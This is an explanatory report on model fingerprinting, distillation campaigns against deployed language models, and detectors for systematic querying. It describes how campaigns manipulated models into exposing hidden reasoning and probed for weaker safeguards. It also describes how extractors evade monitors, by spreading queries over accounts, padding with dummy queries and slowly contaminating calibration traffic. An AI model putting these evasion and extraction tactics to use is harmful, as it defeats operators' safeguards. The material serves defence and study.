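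If two tokens are equally likely, three answers to a prompt agree by chance 25% of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts give unanimous answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks, but they do so in every check after an update that breaks all five ties. An update may break only some of the ties, so Chauvin and colleagues average the distance between old and new answers over the prompts. If an alarm required unanimous answers on all five prompts, an hourly check would still produce about nine chance alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait for a change that lasts. In their own monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

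They tested the method on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, after altering the weights by known amounts. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it scored the changed one as more likely to have been altered about 90% of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with that accuracy would cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that uses only output text, a version of Gao's two-sample test, would cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much, for 88% accuracy. When the only change was a single step of extra training on one example, the border inputs still picked out the changed model 87% of the time.

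Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 low-priced live services from 34 providers for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. The search failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the user never saw the first generated token. The sample did not include expensive flagship models, many of which also hide their reasoning.

In an earlier trial, the researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI confirmed one of them in its public change log, where it reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Nobody has confirmed the causes of the other seven, although two may have been similar replacements.

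### When log probabilities are available

Some of the same researchers had already developed a test that tracks log probabilities instead of answers. If an update moves a token's log probability from −0.693 to −0.701, its probability has fallen from 50% to 49.6%. Someone counting ordinary answers to the prompt at a normal temperature would need about 62,500 of them to notice the fall, but the log probability shows it directly. A few readings are still necessary because the same model's log probabilities vary slightly between requests.

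On the nine altered models, log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate than border inputs at similar cost, but only a fraction of public services return log probabilities. If an operator removes them to hide the model's hidden dimension, customers can still detect changes with border inputs. They first have to search for those inputs, which cost less than half a cent per service on average.

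| Method | Question it answers | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Which known model is this? | Answers from known models | Fixed questions, false alarms under changed settings |
| Two-sample test (Gao and colleagues) | Do the answers match a trusted copy's? | A trusted copy, many samples | Reacts to harmless changes in settings |
| Edge-of-knowledge facts (Fang and colleagues) | Is this the model the seller claims? | The official service | Can miss partial substitution |
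| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | Has anything changed since last time? | Text answers, low temperature | Doesn't show what changed |
| Log-probability tracking | Has anything changed since last time? | Log probabilities | Few services return them |

### Who gains from knowing

Customers can use these tests to catch a reseller that swaps models. Auditors need them because a safety evaluation applies only to the model tested, and its results may no longer hold if the provider later changes the weights. Border inputs are a cheap way to find out when to test again.

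Operators can also use these checks. Chauvin and colleagues report that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An hourly check on each group of servers might have caught the faults earlier, but a check on the combined service might have missed them because most answers came from healthy servers.

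Attackers benefit mainly from learning which model is served, since they can then reuse weaknesses found in another copy of it. Detecting changes to the model helps them less, because it may reveal the day an operator installed a fix but not what the fix does. Competitors care more about the capability profile, which shows where a model is strong enough to be worth copying.

An operator can't prevent much of this by keeping the model's name secret. Identification costs about a dollar where a reference model exists, and attackers can use the same public models as auditors. Telling customers the model's name and version, and announcing changes, gives attackers little they couldn't find out cheaply. Publishing a detailed profile of dangerous skills would reveal more, because outsiders can establish only a lower bound on those skills, while the operator's own tests, run without refusals and with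 proper tools, come closer to the model's true ability.

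## Extraction campaigns against deployed language models

A competitor can copy a model without knowing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The competitor sends many prompts to the "teacher" model, discards the bad answers, and trains a "student" model to predict the remaining ones token by token. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture.

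Extraction campaigns can use small amounts of data. The Straits Times article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each original answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers carried at most about 170 million bits in total. Qwen's 72 billion parameters take up more than a trillion bits at 16 bits each, so the answers could not have determined Qwen's weights, let alone o1's. Nearly everything Qwen could do after this training must have come from its earlier training.

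Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also use a teacher model to grade a student model's answers, or to write tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

### Why a copy may lack the original's safeguards

A deployed model's safeguards consist of separate filters, which stay on the operator's servers, and the model's own trained tendency to refuse. A student model trained on the deployed model's outputs can't inherit the filters. It could learn to refuse if its training data included refusals, but a developer who wants useful answers will probably delete them or avoid asking the deployed model anything it would refuse.

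According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even from exchanges that barely cover those subjects, because it learns to reason better in general. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) raises the same concern about harmless coding tasks, which may teach skills that also help with attacks. Both companies rely on internal research, and Anthropic gives no figures.

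*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described distilled models as "unlikely to retain" Anthropic's safeguards. By September, Anthropic said that the safeguards "do not transfer". The later claim is too strong if it means that distilled models are always unrestricted, because their developers can add their own refusals and filters. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

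### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 12, 2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google inferred from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It named no company, but attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

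On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

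The September report named seven companies and gave counts for five, totaling about 190 million exchanges. The daily averages below are calculated from the report's totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
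| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no counts for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, apparently to collect exchanges from the reseller's customers.

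These totals overstate the number of new answers available for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from 5,380 accounts in ten days. Those customers could have used the tests in the previous section to detect the substitution.

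The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also from September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The list includes StepFun, which Anthropic did not name, but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

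The agencies recommended three actions to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and patterns of use.
2. Subtly change the answers to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
3. Share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because one campaign may use several of them.

### Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning

Many of these campaigns targeted the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Providers often hide this text or show only a summary, partly because another model can learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone.

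On September 30, OpenAI described a July attempt to extract such reasoning from its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began at a low level on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. That is only about four requests per user, so per-account usage limits would probably have missed them. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28. By then the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, according to Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* on the security news site CyberScoop.

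The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer exploit them after the companies acknowledged their report. Their work confirms that this kind of extraction was possible, but it can't show who carried out the July campaign or how much reasoning the operators obtained.

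OpenAI tested how much hidden reasoning helps in copying a model by training two copies of the same student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what users normally see, including summaries. After the first round of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better with smaller budgets, as OKDIARIO reported in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to keep something useful from copiers, but they can still learn a lot from ordinary answers. OpenAI has since strengthened its protections for reasoning.

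### Testing the accusations

All the counts come from companies that compete with the accused or from those companies' government. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it has long supported restricting chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as another reason to do so.

Anthropic said it based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases on confirmation from industry partners. It said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and found that metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. These claims are specific, but outsiders can't check them without the records.

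OpenAI gave less detail. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but Johnson noted that it gave no hard evidence for this. When CyberScoop asked, OpenAI said it was not sharing more "for security reasons". It also didn't say which models the operators had targeted, how often they succeeded, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

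The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. This can't be right, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt.

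The Reuters review is stronger evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, because it cites papers the developers published themselves. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. But these papers don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts or collected millions of exchanges.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

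The most disputed accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot denied that K3 was the product of distillation. Its employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked about training a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

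The dates make it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. Fable could still have played a smaller role, since a developer can add new examples late in training. At the daily rate Anthropic reported for DeepSeek, someone could collect about 13 million exchanges in 15 days.

Anthropic's September report doesn't settle whether Moonshot extracted data from Fable. It describes the campaigns Anthropic found as aimed at its Opus models, and says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The only attempt on Fable that it recounts was Zhipu's. The agencies nevertheless repeated that month their claim that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3.

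The Insider reported in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's answers, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote them or how Moonshot got them. If Greenblatt queried Moonshot's own service, however, some of the answers may have come from Claude itself, through the forwarding that Anthropic later described. Repeating the test on a private copy of K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to release on July 27, would rule that out.

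### How much distillation contributes

Nobody outside the companies appears to have measured how much any of these campaigns improved a particular model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it published no numbers.

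Properly measuring how much a student model gains from a teacher's answers would require training the same student twice with the same computing budget, once with those answers and once with the best available substitute, such as answers from an open model. Only the student's developer has the data to do this. An outsider sees only the finished model and can't tell what it would have been like without the teacher. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but accepts that the gain is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill, the model and the developer's ability to use the data.

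### The law in late 2026

The Straits Times notes that distillation itself is not illegal. An operator's clearest claim is usually for breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. Google treats unauthorised distillation of Gemini as a breach of its terms. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so it is less useful against a company that bought transcripts from a reseller.

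Trade-secret law is less certain. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits acquiring information by "improper means" if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, so a customer who studies ordinary answers through a genuine account has a better defence than someone who uses false identities to extract hidden reasoning. An answer that any customer can obtain is also hard to call secret. Just Security's article describes the status of extracted outputs as a novel question, and computer-fraud law as a more direct fit where someone used fraudulent credentials, though prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China.

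Copyright probably offers little protection for a model's outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that US copyright requires a human author, so text that a model writes without human creative input has no copyright to infringe. Several AI experts made the same point in defence of Moonshot. Critics of the American companies add that they trained their own models on internet material, often without permission.

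The US government had issued warnings and advice by November 2026. Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale distillation in an April memo, according to the security association ASIS International. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider using sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The September advisory contained recommendations but no requirements. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in mid-November, the department referred to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

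The government could add a company to the Entity List with less evidence than a criminal conviction requires. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US interests. But a listing may not stop distillation. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic still reported millions of exchanges from it in 2026.

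### Boundaries and thresholds

None of these disclosures describes attempts to recover a model's weights, its size or the exact threshold of a filter. A competitor probably gains more from the same number of queries by collecting the model's answers than by trying to infer these properties. Alibaba's campaign involved about 150 billion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange. NightVision, described earlier, can use that many tokens to produce a rough estimate of one model's hidden dimension.

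A distilled copy also may not reliably show where the original's decision boundary lies. Its developer wants accurate answers and has no reason to reproduce the original's mistakes or refusals. Anyone using the copy to predict which requests the original would block would first have to compare the two models on requests near the boundary.

In the case closest to boundary mapping, Anthropic observed a trial in which one company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Like Lowd and Meek's spammer, it needed only some inputs that worked, so it did not have to map the boundary or estimate a threshold. If it tried each technique only once, some may have succeeded by chance.

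Zhipu's campaign to extract cyber skills relied on a cruder comparison, since its employees needed to know only which models were less strict. They first tried Fable, but gave up because its stronger cyber safeguards made the attempt less productive. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, according to Anthropic, they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. An operator that tightens the filters on its newest model should therefore also check the older models it still offers.

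## Detecting systematic querying

Operators can rarely detect such campaigns from a single query. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business customer might send that, but variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation.

Each application from the loan questioner in the first example also looked plausible on its own. All eight listed a debt of $10,000, and their incomes were $20,000, $84,000, $52,000, $36,000, $44,000, $48,000, $50,000 and $49,000. The gap between one income and the next halves every time, which real applicants would almost never produce by chance.

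Most patterns that suggest systematic querying also have innocent explanations.

| Pattern | Why inference produces it | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate inputs | Finding a boundary takes many small changes | A customer rewording a request |
| Answers split evenly between "blocked" and "allowed" | Inputs near the threshold are the most informative | A moderator checking borderline posts |
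| Even coverage of a subject | A copy needs training data on all of it | A company running a benchmark |
| Steady volume day and night | A script sends the queries | Any automated product |
| Accounts that act alike | One program spreads its queries over them | A company with several API keys |

### Distances between one customer's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, presented a detector that examines each customer's queries separately:

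1. It measures how far each new query is from the customer's earlier queries that got the same answer, and records the smallest distance.
2. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. It calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how closely the remaining distances follow a bell curve.
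4. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a preset threshold.

Distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks create new inputs by shifting old ones by a fixed amount, so the same few distances recur.

On a handwritten-digit classifier, PRADA detected two such attacks after 120 and 130 queries, and Tramèr's line search after 5,560. These numbers mostly reflect when each attack began sending artificial inputs, because the first two started with 100 ordinary images and the line search started with 5,000 random ones. PRADA raised no false alarms for the classifier's 15 simulated customers, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%.

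A road-sign classifier was harder to protect. The detector setting that gave no false alarms missed one attack. A stricter setting caught it after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive photographs of a sign it was approaching.

An attacker can also hide the pattern by adding dummy queries that fill in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself uses. Someone who copies a model using ordinary photographs may not need to hide anything, because *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to such attacks.

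### Fingerprints of similar inputs

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed a system to detect people who alter an image little by little until a classifier mislabels it. These people usually have to submit thousands of nearly identical images. Comparing one new image with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints of the images instead.

Blacklight first rounds an image's pixel values coarsely, which removes tiny changes. It then turns every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for some image sets) into a number, using a secret hash function that outsiders can't practically reverse. The 50 highest numbers form the image's fingerprint. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with that of any earlier query from any account. A small colour image has 3,053 such runs, and changing one value affects at most 20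 of them, so on average it changes fewer than one of the 50 numbers.

In its original tests on four image tasks, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within about seven queries, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. Rejecting the flagged queries stopped all the attacks from succeeding within 100,000 queries. However, when the attacker could change the image four times as much as usual, Blacklight caught only 40% of the attacks of two types. Its results have also held up less well against later attacks that adapt to this kind of detector.

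Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker avoid detection. But it works on images, and a similar comparison of text could miss related prompts because two prompts can ask for the same thing with hardly a word in common.

### Windows of language-model traffic

For language models, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, proposed in June to test 1,500 requests at a time, from one account or many. Their detector converts each request into a vector that represents its meaning, then compares the window with past traffic using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

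score = average similarity within the window + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches come from the same mix of requests, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. If the averages are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, the score is 0.06. The operator sets the threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with one another, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

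Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods, and the normal queries came from chat logs and standard language data sets. They also adapted six other detectors to the same task.

| Detector | Normal windows flagged | Caught at 5% attack requests | Caught at 10% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
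| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

In its original form, PRADA could not tell attackers from normal users on text. It raised alarms for 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers. The new method needs large windows. On five of the pairs, when 5% of requests were attack requests, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100.

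The 0.3% false-alarm rate is probably too optimistic for a live service, because the normal windows came from the same data as the reference traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the same statistic on 24 weeks of real chat traffic, where topics change over time. Thresholds meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate gave 11.6%.

The past traffic must also be free of attack requests. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of it with attack requests, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows. A patient attacker could contaminate the past traffic by starting slowly. Khilar found that a campaign that grew gradually during the calibration weeks sharply reduced detection by every method tested.

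### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are extracting the model. A detector catches 95% of the extractors and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 95 extractors and about 1,000 honest customers, so only about 9% of its flags are right.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is already low. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a lower rate for its defence against distillation, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* in The Straits Times. The article doesn't specify whether this is a share of accounts or of requests. The proportion of flags that are correct depends just as much on the number of extractors. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to a campaign, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

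A second signal can help a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose the second signal catches 80% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, and the operator acts only on accounts that trigger both.

| Rule | Extractors flagged | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both signals, independent | 76 | 10 | 88% |
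| Both signals, overlapping | 76 | 300 | 20% |

In the last row, 30% of the honest customers who trigger the first signal also trigger the second. This could happen if both measure how evenly a customer covers a subject, because a company running a benchmark would trigger both. Payment records are more likely to add new information. Requiring two signals also means missing 24 extractors instead of 5.

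An operator should match the response to the evidence. One signal might justify a temporary usage cap or a request to verify the customer's identity, while two might justify a review by a person. The operator should ban the account only if that review confirms the suspicion. Li and colleagues similarly preferred rejecting individual queries to banning accounts, partly because a false alarm does more harm when it leads to a ban.

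The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, caps usage, charges for blocked queries, and bans persistent abusers. Charging for blocked queries also penalises customers whom the classifier blocks by mistake, so they need a way to appeal.

Telling customers they have been flagged lets them appeal but also helps attackers test the detector. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had first used invisible safeguards on Fable 5, partly because people can probe visible ones. It called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and began showing users when a safeguard redirected their request to an older model.

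### Queries spread over many accounts

PRADA starts testing a customer only after about 100 queries, so someone who spreads 3,000 queries evenly over 31 accounts never triggers it. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) shows how much an operator can miss this way, using a monitor that estimates how much of a model users' queries have revealed. After 1,000 queries per user, the estimate was 28% for one user, 51% for three users who pooled their answers, and 69% for five who did.

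Khilar simulated campaigns of 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Tests of individual accounts caught almost none of these campaigns. Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics differ from normal traffic in the same way. On 17 weeks of traffic kept aside for the final test, it caught campaigns built from standard data sets in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When the campaigns mixed in ordinary prompts, the best version of the monitor still caught them in 50–96% of weeks.

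These campaigns made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test, a far larger share than most operators would face. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined few false alarms with good detection. In the example above, extractors are only 0.01% of accounts.

### Linking accounts

Finding the rest of a campaign is much easier once an operator has identified some of its accounts. In earlier tests on Khilar's development data, at least 94% of the accounts identified by a flag belonged to the campaign, but these made up only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, a search for others with similar requests recovered 96–100% of them. That test assumed the operator knew how large the campaign was.

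Timing can link accounts even when their prompts have nothing in common. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. Suppose a program shares 40 accounts among eight processes, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request. The number of requests in progress stays close to eight, and each account is busy about 20% of the time. Forty independent customers who were each busy as often would also average eight requests in progress, but the number would usually vary between about 3 and 13.

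Khilar started with 20% of a group's accounts and used such patterns to rank all other accounts. Within 20 minutes, a random account from the group ranked above a random outside account 92–100% of the time, for several kinds of program. An attacker can avoid this by giving each process its own account. When usage limits were tight and the attacker could run few requests at once, doing so cut the number of requests to 55–61% of what it would otherwise be.

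Operators can also compare payment methods, network addresses and devices across accounts. Sharing this information with each other can help them identify the first few accounts in a campaign, since a payment card that one company has linked to distillation may also appear in another's records. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers, but gives no figures for how much this helps.

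Detecting systematic querying can reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic said it had used network addresses and request metadata to attribute each campaign to a specific AI developer. A critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* took this to mean that the company can identify its users fairly easily. Sharing records also exposes customers' information to companies they never dealt with. Detectors differ in how much they need to store. PRADA may keep up to 30 megabytes of a customer's images, Blacklight keeps only hashes, and the timing method needs no content. An operator could use timing first and read prompts only from accounts that it links to a known campaign.

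### Honest customers who look like extractors

A company that spreads its work over several of its own API keys produces the same timing pattern as a campaign. Evaluators are just as hard to distinguish from a campaign by the content of their queries. In Khilar's tests, groups of three or ten accounts running a standard school mathematics benchmark triggered the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did.

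A better detector can't completely solve this problem. Khilar proves that if honest groups that behave exactly like a campaign appear in a share π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If such groups appear in 10% of weeks and the operator accepts 1% false alarms, the test can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. This limit may apply to a campaign that forwards real customers' requests, because its prompts are genuine.

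The operator therefore needs information from outside the queries. Evaluators could register their accounts and say roughly what they plan to send, so the operator can exempt that traffic from automatic penalties. But attackers can register too. Anthropic says fraudulent accounts were most often opened through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. An exemption should therefore cover a stated number of queries and expire on a fixed date.

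### Testing a detector

The most direct way to test a detector is to replay a permitted extraction run in recorded traffic. An authorised tester extracts a copy of the model and saves every query with its time. The operator then inserts these queries into traffic from weeks not used to set the detector's thresholds, and runs the detector unchanged. The main result is the number of queries sent before the first alarm. The tester should also train a copy on only those queries and report its fidelity to the original model, because the alarm comes too late if those queries are already enough to make a good copy.

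The operator should repeat the test with the queries spread over 10 and 50 accounts, and with attack requests making up 10%, 5% and 1% of the traffic. Running the test on the same weeks without the attack gives the false-alarm rate. Those weeks should include a benchmark run and a company with several API keys, since those customers are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. Khilar warns against counting every window as a separate test. Zero false alarms in 960 windows would suggest a true rate below about 0.3%, but if the windows come from only 24 weeks, the rate could be as high as 12%.

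Past bans are a poor substitute for replaying known attacks when testing a detector, because nobody knows how many extractors the operator missed. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector on simulated traffic in which the true attackers were known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have had.

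The number of queries before the first alarm is useful only when compared with the query budgets on the worksheet. An alarm after 1,500 queries would stop most attempts to distil a language model early on, but it would come too late to protect a capability profile, which may take 1,000 queries, or the loan threshold, which took eight.

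## Limiting what each answer reveals

An operator who can't detect eight queries in time can still make each answer less informative. It makes sense to start with methods that barely affect honest users, since other methods give some of these users worse answers.

### Withholding and rounding scores

A service can stop returning numbers, such as scores, that its customers don't use. For a straight boundary over 20 features, someone trying to infer the model would then need about 400 labels instead of 21 scores, and would learn only the boundary, not the parameters. Withholding scores gives less protection against someone who trains a copy of the model on its answers. It doesn't affect customers who act only on the decision, but a moderator who sorts posts by score would no longer be able to.

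Rounding still gives such customers a coarse score. Suppose the bank rounds its scores to two decimal places, and someone with $10,000 of debt scores 0.50 with an income of $50,000 and 0.51 with an income of $50,400. Nine more queries between those incomes can locate, to within a dollar, the income at which the rounded score changes, where the true score must be 0.505. A precise reading of the score therefore takes eleven queries instead of one, and finding the bank's three parameters takes about 33 instead of three. Rounding to one decimal place leaves fewer of these change points, but a questioner needs only three.

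### Hiding response times

Suppose a service answers a new prompt in 0.8 seconds and a stored prompt in 0.2 seconds. Delaying every answer to 0.8 seconds hides which prompts other customers have sent, but everyone loses the faster replies. Storing each customer's prompts separately also hides this, and customers still get fast replies when they repeat their own prompts, though the operator has to do some extra computing.

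Neither measure hides the model's own running speed, which reveals its depth. Random delays are a poor remedy. If they vary with a standard deviation of one second, the average of 900 response times has a standard error of 0.033 seconds, small enough to detect a difference of 0.1 seconds. Since a service can't answer early, delays that vary this much will typically add about a second to every honest request. Releasing answers only at half-second intervals delays them by a quarter of a second on average, but a questioner can still lengthen a prompt until the answer moves to the next interval, just as one can search for the point where a rounded score changes.

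### Limiting volume and access

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the capability of a distilled copy depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains. Usage limits therefore reduce that leak. A limit of 1,000 queries per account per day wouldn't hinder a threshold search, and it would delay a capability profile by a day at most. Under that limit, about 27,000 accounts would need a year to make the ten billion queries that NightVision needs. That number of accounts is close to the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to get.

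Restricting access by verified purpose is stronger because most questioners then get no answers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. Security staff outside the group cannot use those features even if their work is legitimate. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards on the general version might flag legitimate activity by mistake. Someone could still obtain access under a false identity.

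### Fresh noise and fixed noise

A questioner can average out random noise that a service draws afresh for each query, so adding noise to a score is not necessarily safer than rounding it. Repeated queries about the same application return the same true score with different errors, which tend to cancel when averaged. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of n answers has a standard error of 0.05/√n, which is 0.005 after 100 queries and 0.0005 after 10,000.

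The service can make repeating a query useless by computing the noise from the application and a secret key. But an application with one dollar more income gets different noise, although its true score differs by at most 0.000025. A questioner who averages the answers to 100 applications with incomes a dollar apart learns about as much as from 100 answers to the same application with new noise each time.

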